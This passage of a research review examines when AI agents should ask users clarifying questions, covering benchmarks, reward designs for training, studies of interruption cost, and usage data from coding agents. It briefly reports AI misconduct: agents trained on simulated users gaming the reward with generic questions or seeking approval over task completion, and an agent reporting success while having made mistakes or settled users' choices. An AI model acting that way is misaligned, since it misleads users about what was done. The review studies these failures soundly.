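Suppose two agents both succeed 10% of the time without asking questions and 24% of the time after three. The first agent reaches 20% after one question and 22% after two, so its score, the average gain over 10%, is (10 + 12 + 14) / 3 = 12 points. The second reaches only 12% and 14%, so it scores (2 + 4 + 14) / 3 ≈ 6.7 points. Agents therefore score higher if they ask the most useful question first.

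Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIN*, tested different limits on an agent of their own.

| Questions allowed | Average asked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.6% |
| One about appearance | 1.0 | 20.6% |
| One about appearance, up to three to confirm the object | 1.8 | 17.4% |
| One of each kind | 2.1 | 22.0% |
| One about appearance, up to three about the route | 2.7 | 22.6% |
| One about appearance, no limit on the others | 4.6 | 25.4% |

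The first question added 9 points. Going from one question to an average of 4.6 added another 4.8, or about 1.3 points per question. LHAW's experiment with busy and waiting users found a similar decline. But the first question here is always about appearance, and an agent that knows only the word "chair" is unlikely to pick the right one. The large first gain may be due more to that missing description than to any general advantage of first questions. The benchmark has 500 test searches, so differences of two or three points between the middle rows could be chance.

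The row with extra confirmation questions is the only one where more questions came with a lower success rate. If the drop is real, the rules for answering may have contributed. The simulated user says "yes" only if the target is in view and within three metres, so an agent that asks about the right chair from slightly too far away is told "no" and rules it out.

How the agent used the answers mattered as much as how many questions it asked. SAIN keeps a lasting record of each answer, storing a description as a list of facts about the target, directions as a marked corridor on the agent's map, and a "yes" or "no" as a label on a particular object. When Cao and colleagues stopped the marked corridor from influencing where the agent went next, the agent still asked 4.75 questions per search, but its success rate fell from 25.4% to 19.0%. That is slightly below the rate for an agent that asked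 one question and used the answer properly.

Many of the remaining failures have little to do with conversation. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied another agent's 373 failed searches. In 32% of them, the target never came into view, and better directions might have helped. In 41%, it appeared only briefly, in camera images that the agent skipped to save time. In another 20%, the agent found the object and sometimes confirmed it with the user, but stopped in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to mark every possible target in the skipped images, and report a success rate 16.6% higher than that of the best earlier method on this benchmark.

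Other recent work is about which questions an agent should ask. The agent in *ProCompNav* (2026) collects possible targets as it explores, then asks about features that only some of them have until one target is left. With eight cabinets, the agent needs three questions if each halves the group, but could need seven if each rules out only one. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) penalizes questions through a weighted success rate, so an agent can't improve its score simply by asking about everything.

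### What the benchmarks leave out

The table compares these benchmarks with InterruptBench, in which the user interrupts an agent working on a website. The table leaves out Morae, which is an agent rather than a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Setting | May the agent ask? | Repeatedly? | Do goals conflict? | Do goals change? | How success is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebLINX | Real websites, recorded | Only by predicting a recorded message | No live replies | Not by design | They develop during the recording | Similarity to each recorded step |
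| MT-Mind2Web | Real websites, recorded | No | No | No | The user adds details and tasks | Match with recorded actions |
| InterruptBench | Simulated websites | No | No | No | Yes, and the user says so | Final request met within a number of actions |
| InteractWeb-Bench | Building websites | Yes | Yes | Some requests contradict themselves, with one correct version | No | Weighted share of requirements met |
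| AppWorld-UL | Nine simulated apps | Yes | Yes | Some goals are impossible | Only when the agent reports a problem | Final state of the apps, and all necessary questions asked |
| iPrefBench | 26 simulated phone apps | Yes | Yes | A request may go against past habits | Before the task starts | All criteria met, with recall and precision reported separately |
| Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation | Scanned houses, recorded | The people could, but the agent can't | The people could | No | No | Metres of progress towards the goal |
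| DialNav | Scanned houses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Stopping in the right room |
| VL-LN | Scanned houses | Yes | Yes, up to a limit | No | No | Stopping near the right object |

None of the nine benchmarks includes a user whose goals must be weighed against each other. When goals conflict, the user has a correct version or an alternative ready, and the agent only has to ask for it.

None of them rewards an agent for checking whether an earlier answer still holds, either. InterruptBench includes changes but no questions. In AppWorld-UL, the user's goal changes only after the agent has reported a problem. iPrefBench counts checking on a changed habit as a mistake. *AcCoRD* comes closer than any of the nine because its simulated customers form preferences during the conversation, but its published scores don't show whether an agent notices that an old preference may no longer hold.

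Ning and colleagues' comparison of iPrefBench with 20 other benchmarks points to a similar gap. Only two of the 20 combine details the agent can infer from a user's history with details it has to ask for, and neither assesses whether the agent's questions were necessary. The comparison doesn't cover conflicting goals or users who change their minds.

AppWorld-UL's method could be used to test the missing combination. Its simulated user already works from a written list of answers, so researchers could add an answer about how to trade off price against time, change it partway through a task without telling the agent, and see whether the agent asks again before buying a ticket.

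## Training agents to ask

How readily a model asks questions depends partly on what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual scoring rules do little to reward asking.

The agent is choosing between plan A, the cheaper trip, and plan B, the early one. There is a 0.6 probability that the consultant wants plan A. If training awards 1 point for booking the right plan and grades each reply separately, booking plan A immediately earns 0.6 points on average. Asking "Does cost or arrival time matter more?" earns nothing because it doesn't book a trip, so the model learns to guess.

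Grading only the finished trip can give the question credit, since the answer may lead to the right booking. But a single grade for a long task is only a faint signal of which action made the difference. The grade also doesn't account for the consultant's time, so ten careless questions get the same grade as one good one if both lead to the right trip. Training agents to imitate example conversations requires no grades, but Su and Healey's small models learned from such examples when to ask without getting much better at answering.

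### Crediting a question for what comes after it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, grade a reply by simulating what happens next. For each reply the model might give, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. If h is the conversation so far, m the reply, f a simulated continuation and g the user's goal, then

reward(m) = average over f of R(h, m, f; g)

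The reward R adds a measure of task success to a model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. Asking about cost and arrival time earns nearly the full point, because the simulated rest of the conversation includes the user's answer and the right booking. Later turns can also raise the score of a wrong guess, since the simulated user may correct it. Asking therefore has the largest advantage over guessing when a mistake is hard to undo.

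One example in the paper compares two replies to a request for code that splits a text file into words. Reply A is finished code that also changes everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. Reply B asks about the user's preferences. A helpfulness judge rated A higher, as it looked more complete. Scoring by task success alone gave both replies zero, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. Only the reward that took the next two or three turns into account was much higher for B.

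Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in this way raised its success rate on coding problems from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% when it was only instructed to ask questions. In mathematics, its success rate rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% with the instruction. The trained model also wrote less per conversation, so users had less to read even though it asked more questions.

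After training on coding, the model also asked for clarification more often on a set of questions about short texts, but not very selectively. The rate rose from 16% to 53% in ambiguous cases and from 10% to 28% in clear ones.

### Charging for the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, put a price on each question. They took coding and research tasks with precise instructions and had a model rewrite them vaguely, which cut the coding instructions from 194 words to 11 on average. The simulated user keeps the precise version. The reward for a whole trajectory is the sum of three terms:

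| Term | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The task's own score | None |
| Effort demanded of the user | 0.05 if every question is easy to answer | 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, 0.5 for each one that would take real work |
| Fit to how the user likes to be asked | 0.05 for following the preference fully | Usually 0.1 to 0.5 per violation, or 1 for asking a user who wants no questions |

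A question is easy for the user if the precise instructions contain the answer, but takes real work if the user would have to inspect the code. The training formula also limits the total reward to between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this means an agent that fails the task completely loses nothing more by pestering the user, and one that succeeds completely gains nothing from the bonuses.

The researchers defined 20 preferences about questions and used 12 in training. Some of the 12 concern when or how much to ask: only at the beginning, never, at least three times, or only after the agent has tried to solve the problem itself. Others concern form, such as asking one question at a time or offering multiple choice. The eight held back for testing all concern form or language, such as asking in Italian, in capital letters, without commas, in exactly three sentences, or with a joke.

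The table shows scores, from 0 to 100, for finding the functions in a program that need changing. Each score is an average over all 20 preferences.

| Reward used in training | Task success | Low effort for the user | Fit to the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39 | 44 | 69 |
| Task success only | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| Task success and effort | 55 | 87 | 47 |
| Task success and fit | 53 | 38 | 94 |
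| All three | 56 | 76 | 89 |

An agent trained only on task success solved the tasks as well as one trained on all three reward terms, but it became worse at respecting the user's preferences. The other two terms had to be rewarded together, because rewarding only one made the agent worse on the other than it was before training.

On the eight unseen preferences, the fit score kept rising when training included the fit term. Without the term, the score rose at first and then fell after about 100 training steps. In that case, the score for asking questions in JSON, a structured data format, fell from about 100 to 30. So with the fit term, the agent learned to follow instructions about its questions even when it had not practised those instructions. But none of the unseen preferences concerns when or whether to ask, so these results provide little evidence of how the agent would treat a user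 with an unfamiliar view on being interrupted.

The size of the penalties also matters. In preliminary runs without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.7 questions per task, of which 51% were good. With both, it asked 1.1, of which 93% were good. The penalties removed most of the bad questions, but also more than half of the good ones, which fell from 2.4 per task to 1.0.

### Preferences about being asked

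Users in that experiment state how they want to be asked, but real users more often show it by getting impatient. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can infer such preferences from how the user behaves. It defines 31 settings for 14 features of an interaction, such as how often the agent should ask for confirmation, how fast it should go and how it should handle errors. The simulated user has one of these settings but never states it. For example, a user who likes a fast pace might give the whole task in one short message.

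In PrefIx, an agent asks for confirmation or explains a step by calling a tool, as it would to search or make a booking. This lets the researchers compare the agent's actions with the ones expected for the user's setting. Taking preferences into account raised the average rating of the user's experience by 7.6% across four models, with gains ranging from 3.6% for Kimi K2 to 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The match with users' preferences improved by 18.5%. Language models gave these ratings, which agreed only moderately to fairly well with people's ratings (correlations of 0.52 to 0.78).

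*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that works for the same person for months. The paper simulates four users, modelled on television characters with the names changed, over 99 sessions across four months. Each user has separate preferences for work and personal life on 14 features. For example, a user might let the assistant act alone at work but insist on approving any message to family. Five of each user's preferences change during this period, each after an event such as an action by the assistant that has an unwanted consequence.

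The researchers combined four memory systems with four language models. Three of the systems search past conversations for relevant passages, and assistants using them chose the right way to interact no more reliably than an assistant with no memory. Assistants using the fourth system, which keeps notes in files, did better but applied preferences where they didn't belong. Such an assistant might, for example, treat permission to act alone on work tasks as permission to do the same in family matters.

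Agents also tended to fall back on their usual habits even when they had the right preference available. Similarly, in the StateForge experiment, a correct list of the user's current requirements recovered less than half of the lost performance. Better memory would therefore solve only part of the problem. Training could address these habits, but Sun and colleagues' reward does so only for preferences that users state and never change.

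### Rewarding a question for the uncertainty it removes

Penalties for effort discourage bad questions without saying much about what makes a good one. A more direct approach rewards a question for what it reveals about the user's goal. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible goal. Suppose the consultant could want any of four trips, all equally likely: a cheap or an early flight, combined with a quiet or a central hotel. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Asking "Cheap or early?" leaves two equally likely trips, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit.

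If four trips are equally likely, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which one the user wants. Asking "Do you want the cheap flight and the quiet hotel?" yields less information than a question that splits the trips evenly, which yields 1 bit. A "yes" identifies the trip, but the user gives that answer only one time in four. A "no" leaves three trips, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the question yields 0.81 bits.

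Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turned this measure into a reward. An agent can't list every goal a user might have, but the researchers know the true one during training. They have the model estimate the probability of a written description of that goal before and after the user's answer:

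reward = [log P(goal | after the answer) − log P(goal | before the question)] / L

where L is the length of the description in tokens. In the travel example, a true answer to "Cheap or early?" raises the probability of the right trip from 1/4 to 1/2, and the base-2 logarithm of this doubling is again 1. Not asking leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0. A question that brings in irrelevant material can lower the probability, in which case it earns less than silence.

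The researchers used the reward to train a small separate model, the clarifier, which monitors an agent and decides after each tool call whether to ask the user a question. They trained it on simulated customer service for a shop, then tested it on other shop tasks and on 50 airline tasks, a type it had not seen in training.

The clarifier raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model nearly five times its size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%. Most of the clarifier's gain came from the airline tasks, where a single task accounts for two percentage points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

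Comparisons with other rewards suggest that information was the right thing to reward. With one of the agents, success on the airline tasks was 14.3% without a clarifier and 17.3% with the one trained on the information reward. Success fell to 8.0% when a model judge rewarded the quality of the questions, and to 10.0% when the reward counted only the probability after the answer, without subtracting the probability before. That last version also rewards certainty the model already had, so it doesn't single out the questions that helped.

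Like other measures of information, the reward doesn't account for what is at stake, so an agent gets no extra reward for asking about a non-refundable fare before asking about the style of the hotel. Calculating the reward also requires the true goal, which is available in training but not in ordinary use.

### Asking now for later tasks

These rewards value a question only for the task in hand. Active Preference Acquisition, the method with which Wang and colleagues showed that a seat preference can be worth learning for the sake of later flights, looks further ahead. It is a rule for choosing questions rather than a way of training a model. For each unknown preference, it calculates

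value = Σ (expected number of future tasks × share in which the preference matters × average gain when it does) − cost of asking

A question's value is a sum over types of task, such as booking a flight or a restaurant. A language model estimates how often each type will come up, and a program calculates how much the answer helps by solving sample tasks with and without it. Answering takes effort from the user and risks revealing something private. The agent asks the questions with the most value relative to that effort and risk, up to a limit for each interaction.

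The researchers tested the rule on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of which were hidden at first. The table shows averages over 10 tasks. Net benefit is the total value of the results minus the penalties for asking.

| Rule | Questions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Value each question for the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
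| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Perfect knowledge of answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The new rule beat the one that considers only the current task by 0.09, a difference that chance could explain. Its advantage depends on how many tasks the user stays for. It was very slightly behind after one task and ahead by 0.175 after 20. Among users who had at least one preference whose benefit comes only through repeated use, the advantage after 20 tasks was 0.26, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

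The planner with perfect knowledge acquired only 45% of those preferences, far fewer than under the rule, but achieved a higher net benefit. This suggests that the rule makes agents ask too much. Predicting each user's future tasks worked no better than assuming that all types of task were equally common. The simulated users' preferences also never change, which favours asking early. If the consultant's taste in seats might change by spring, the formula overestimates the value of an answer given in January.

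### Whether the training works with other users

An agent trained on simulated users might learn what works on the simulator rather than what helps people. To check for this, Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5-Nano playing the user, then tested it with four other models in that role. Task success stayed between 55 and 58, and fit to the user's preference stayed between 83 and 96. But all five models come from OpenAI and followed similar instructions, so they may share quirks.

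In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Another was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then tested the assistants with a new simulator, trained on a later set of real messages, and had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks.

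| Assistant | Score with its training partner | Score with the new simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing model | 88.5 | 73.0 | 51% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58% |

When tested with the role-playing model it was trained on, the assistant scored 20 points more than the untrained one. The gain fell to 12 points with a simulator it had not trained with, and vanished with people. Improvement with an unfamiliar simulator therefore doesn't show that people will benefit, although tests with the simulators did put the assistants in the right order. Training with a larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, but training with a larger simulator based on real messages did. The conversations were mostly short and involved no tools,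 so the results may not fully apply to agents on long tasks.

An agent trained with a simulated user can earn reward without helping anyone. If the simulated user reveals its goal in reply to any question, the agent can earn the reward by asking something generic. Deng and colleagues guarded against this with a strict simulator that gave information only in reply to a specific and relevant question. A simulator may also agree with the agent's mistakes, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can then learn to win approval instead of completing the task. The risk is greatest when the reward includes the simulated user's satisfaction. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers gave uniformly positive feedback where real customers expressed dissatisfaction.

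More realistic simulators seem to reduce the problem. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the usual simulators and real people. An agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded in 64% of customer-service conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when leading models played the customer. They trained their own simulator on human conversations and on people's reports of what they were thinking as they wrote. They also trained it to imitate 13 awkward habits of real users, such as withholding their criteria or refusing to clarify.

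Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulated users new to both groups. They scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. They did better even with GPT-5.6, which is closely related to GPT-5.5. The researchers did not test the trained agents with people, which is the most important comparison given Suh and colleagues' result.

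One of the 13 habits is shifting the requirements little by little, so agents trained with MIMESIS get some practice with users whose wishes change. The rewards of Wu, Sun and Deng and their colleagues don't provide this practice, because each assumes one fixed goal per conversation. The scores don't show whether the agents trained with MIMESIS learned to check an old answer before relying on it. Training could teach this directly by changing the simulated user's goal without telling the agent, and rewarding the agent for asking again before it makes a purchase it can't undo.

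## What studies with people show

In the training experiments, the researchers set the penalty for asking questions, and their simulated users were never busy with anything else. Studies with people give some idea of how much questions burden them and when they want to be asked, although most of these studies are small and few involve a task as long as planning a trip.

### Choices that users didn't know they had

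Recorded commands from four blind or low-vision people shaped Morae. The four had sent 638 messages to the earlier agent, which was based on GPT-4. Peng and colleagues excluded greetings, questions about what a website could do, and requests that no agent could have carried out on the site, which left 576 tasks.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't finish | 92 |
| It reported success and was right | 189 |
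| It reported success but had made a plain mistake | 113 |
| It reported success but had settled a choice that belonged to the user | 182 |

Only 39% of the 484 reported successes were real, and unsettled choices spoiled more tasks than plain mistakes did. In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in interviews afterwards, participants hadn't known there was a choice. The researchers picked only three ambiguous tasks per person to discuss, so this figure is best read as "nearly all". One participant said that without the interview "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price". A sighted person watching the screen might have spotted the other bottles of water, but someone who had left the agent to work alone would not. An agent therefore can't rely on users to object when it chooses for them.

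All four participants still valued the agent. On the tasks from the interviews, they succeeded 40% of the time with the agent, compared with 25% with a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task rather than 217.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Morae goes through the same procedure at every step. If the user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, it works like this:

1. Morae first carries out any critical actions, which are those that apply the user's stated wishes or bring up information needed to spot a choice. Here, it searches for the water and sorts the results by price.
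2. It then writes itself questions about what might be unclear, such as whether several products fit equally well or whether the website has filled in a default. It answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". Only a "yes" counts as an ambiguity, so Morae doesn't stop for everything it can't work out.
3. If it finds an ambiguity but lacks the details the user would need to choose, it collects them. Three waters might share the lowest price, so it looks up their flavours and ratings.
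4. Once it has the details, it pauses and shows the options in a short form. If it finds no ambiguity, it carries on.

### Why it helps to see the options first

The researchers tested this procedure on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. On those tasks, an agent succeeded only if it paused at the step the researchers had marked, on average step 3.8. The table compares Morae with three simpler versions and with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that it made.

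| Agent | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Checks written at the first step | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| New checks at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

The version that wrote its checks at the first step used the same list for the whole task. That list is unlikely to cover flavour, because nothing on the screen before the search shows that three waters will tie on price. The version that wrote new checks at every step caught more of the choices, but two thirds of its pauses were wrong, often because it stopped before it had anything useful to show. Morae also writes new checks at every step but carries out the critical actions first, and its precision was nearly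 twice as high.

The scoring exaggerates the advantage of waiting, because it counts any pause before the marked step as a mistake. If the consultant forgets to give a travel date, the agent loses nothing by asking for it immediately. The results support waiting when the choice is between options the agent hasn't found yet.

Even Morae got about two in five of its pauses wrong and missed three in ten of the necessary ones. It beat Operator by 15 points on tasks that needed a pause and lost by 11 on those that didn't. Its overall lead of 55.2% to 53.1% depends on having equal numbers of the two kinds of task. In the field study, 38% of the reported successes had needed a pause, and with that mix Operator would have led by about one point. Both agents are now out of date, but the comparison between Morae and its simpler versions should hold up better because they all used the same model.

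### Ten people and three agents

Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the agent Morae is based on. The tasks involved a shop, a calendar and a document editor. The table shows averages.

| Measure | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
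| Usefulness, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took about 50% longer than Operator, mainly because of the time they spent making choices. The pauses may not be the only reason they preferred it. Morae also played a sound for each action and confirmed each result, while Operator showed its work as a stream of images, which made the results hard to check with a screen reader. The sample was small, and these participants have more reason than most people to want an agent to describe the options. The tasks were also short, so the trial doesn't show how people would feel about a fourth or fifth question. One participant was happy for the agent to proceed without asking, but expected others to want more pauses and suggested letting each user set how often the agent pauses.

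### What an interruption costs

Morae's users were waiting for it to finish, but the consultant would more likely be doing other work when a question arrived. Two experiments that predate AI agents measured how such interruptions affect people.

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one part ended and the next began. From these marks, they predicted that the best moments to interrupt would fall between clearly separate parts, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would fall within a part, such as while typing. Sixteen students then edited text, summarised videos and searched for publications. In most trials, a news story filled the screen at a predicted best, predicted worst or random moment, and the student had to choose a headline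 for it.

Students reported 56% more annoyance, 49% more frustration and 55% more time pressure when the software interrupted them at the worst moments than at the best. They also rated the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. But the timing had no significant effect on how long the work took or how quickly they returned to it.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, examined whether interruptions are less disruptive when they relate to the current task. The 48 participants, mostly German students, answered emails as the personnel manager of a medium-sized company. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions about either personnel or unrelated matters, such as hot dogs for the company party. The ratings in the table are on a 20-point scale.

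| Measure | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Not counting the time spent on interruptions, people finished faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, and they made no more errors. They wrote slightly shorter emails and seem to have hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. Measuring only speed and accuracy would therefore have missed the harm. Questions on the same topic were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so an agent can't assume that its question is harmless just because the consultant is already working on the trip.

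The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to agents. Few agents would interrupt every two minutes, and answering the questions in these experiments didn't help people with their own tasks, as answering a clarifying question should. The findings on timing are easier to apply. An agent can hold a question until the user reaches a natural break and meanwhile work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. It often can't see what the user is doing, but it can recognise one good moment to ask, which is just after the user has sent it a message.

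### Checking the work partway through

An agent can also interrupt to have the user check its work so far. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked being able to check only at the end. When the result was wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then built a model that estimates how long each of these stages takes and places checks to minimise the expected total time. The model places checks more often when the agent's steps are less reliable.

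In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where the checks reduced the time by about 29%. They reduced it by 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. This fits the theory that information loses value as an agent commits to a plan.

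Most participants (81%) preferred the checks during the task, and 77% disagreed that they disrupted their flow. But the conditions favoured checking. Every task in the time comparison contained an error, while the reliability figures behind the model imply that about a third of such tasks would have none, and in those, extra checks would only take up time. Participants also had nothing else to do, and they were looking for mistakes with a known right answer. A check could also give the consultant a chance to mention that the meeting has moved, but the experiment didn't test changes like that.

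### When people find questions unwelcome

Participants in the same experiment wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial. One participant wanted checks while the agent planned a trip, but only at the end when it added groceries to a basket. But agents often made mistakes on the shopping tasks, so the model scheduled more checks there than people expected. An agent that asks about something the user considers trivial may need to explain why it is asking, for example because an item is out of stock.

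Software developers also want questions at some points more than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Pausing for ambiguity was more popular among developers who said they stepped in when agents misunderstood a task (66%) than among the rest (40%). Developers also rated how much independence they gave their agents. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%, so a rule based only on the type of task would suit many developers badly.

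People disagree about whether an agent should ask questions during a task or afterwards. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of teaching household robots about a person's belongings, one participant found "chatting while working quite pleasant", while another found the many detailed questions disruptive. A third preferred to answer later, somewhere comfortable, even if it meant remembering more. Some questions came too slowly, and one participant had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Another wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Questions can wait if the robot is learning for next time, but not if the agent needs the answer to complete the current task, such as buying the right ticket.

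How a question reads also affects how much effort it seems to demand. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, score each question by

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read and answer, out of 20, and v is how useful the answer is likely to be, out of 10. A clear and useful question with r = 18 and v = 9 costs 1.2. An equally clear one whose answer is already in the conversation, with v = 1, costs 2. A language model gives the scores. When human annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure about which demanded more effort 75% of the time, leaving out ties. They were judging transcripts, however, so the measure leaves out the annoyance of being interrupted.

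In tests with simulated users, limiting agents to between one and three questions per customer-service task cut this cost by 36% to 73%. The agents still earned 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned without a limit, so many of the questions they gave up must have been worth little.

Users may also leave a question unanswered because they don't notice it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten people directly answered the clarifying questions in a chatbot's long replies. Some overlooked them, and one thought they were rhetorical. In an earlier round with shorter replies, all or nearly all participants had answered. An agent that includes a question in a long progress report may wrongly take silence to mean that the user has no preference.

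### How questions can make people less careful

Users may also trust the result too much after answering questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions with three firm requirements each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw one immediately. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements. In one case, the assistant recommended a lock that the user could install without help, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

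| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were partly right to accept more recommendations, because the questions had made the recommendations fit their preferences better. But they also accepted more of the faulty recommendations, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of those, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer, and participants didn't have to use the lock they chose.

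Approval requests may get just as little attention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they accepted code they didn't fully understand. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show whether either caused the other.

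An agent should therefore not treat the user's final approval as proof that it got everything right. If it has asked the consultant whether to put price or location first for a hotel, the consultant may see a hotel in the right place and overlook that the booking is for the wrong night. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should take the most care in checking the parts it has asked about, since users are least likely to check those.

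## What records of agents in use show

Most of those studies gave a small number of people short tasks that the researchers chose. Records of agents in everyday use cover far more people and some much longer tasks. But nearly all the public evidence comes from software development. Logs also contain only what the user typed, which may differ from what the user wanted.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

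Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

The theory recommends asking more questions on complex tasks if those tasks leave out more information and a wrong guess wastes more work. But complex tasks also tend to take more actions, so an agent that asked at a fixed rate per action would also tend to ask more questions on them, even if it never judged whether it was unsure.

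Claude itself sorted the reasons for 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
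| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to offer a choice nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. Many of these choices probably couldn't have come up in questions at the start, because an agent usually has to look at the code before it can propose two ways of changing it. The consultant's choice between a cheap flight and an early one is similar. Another third of the stops had little to do with preferences, since the agent lacked test results or access it needed.

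Requirement changes look rare in this table. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If 5% of those interruptions changed the requirements, that is about one turn in 400 for new users and one in 220 for experienced users. The true rate is probably much higher, because users can also wait for the agent to finish and change the requirements in their next message, which doesn't count as an interruption. Waiting is usually easy, since half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Only about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, but a wrong assumption can do the most damage in those turns before the user sees any result.

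Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupted it more often. Some of this may be due to the product, which asks for approval of every action until the user changes the settings. The pattern still suggests that people welcome routine approval requests less as they get used to an agent, even though they still correct it.

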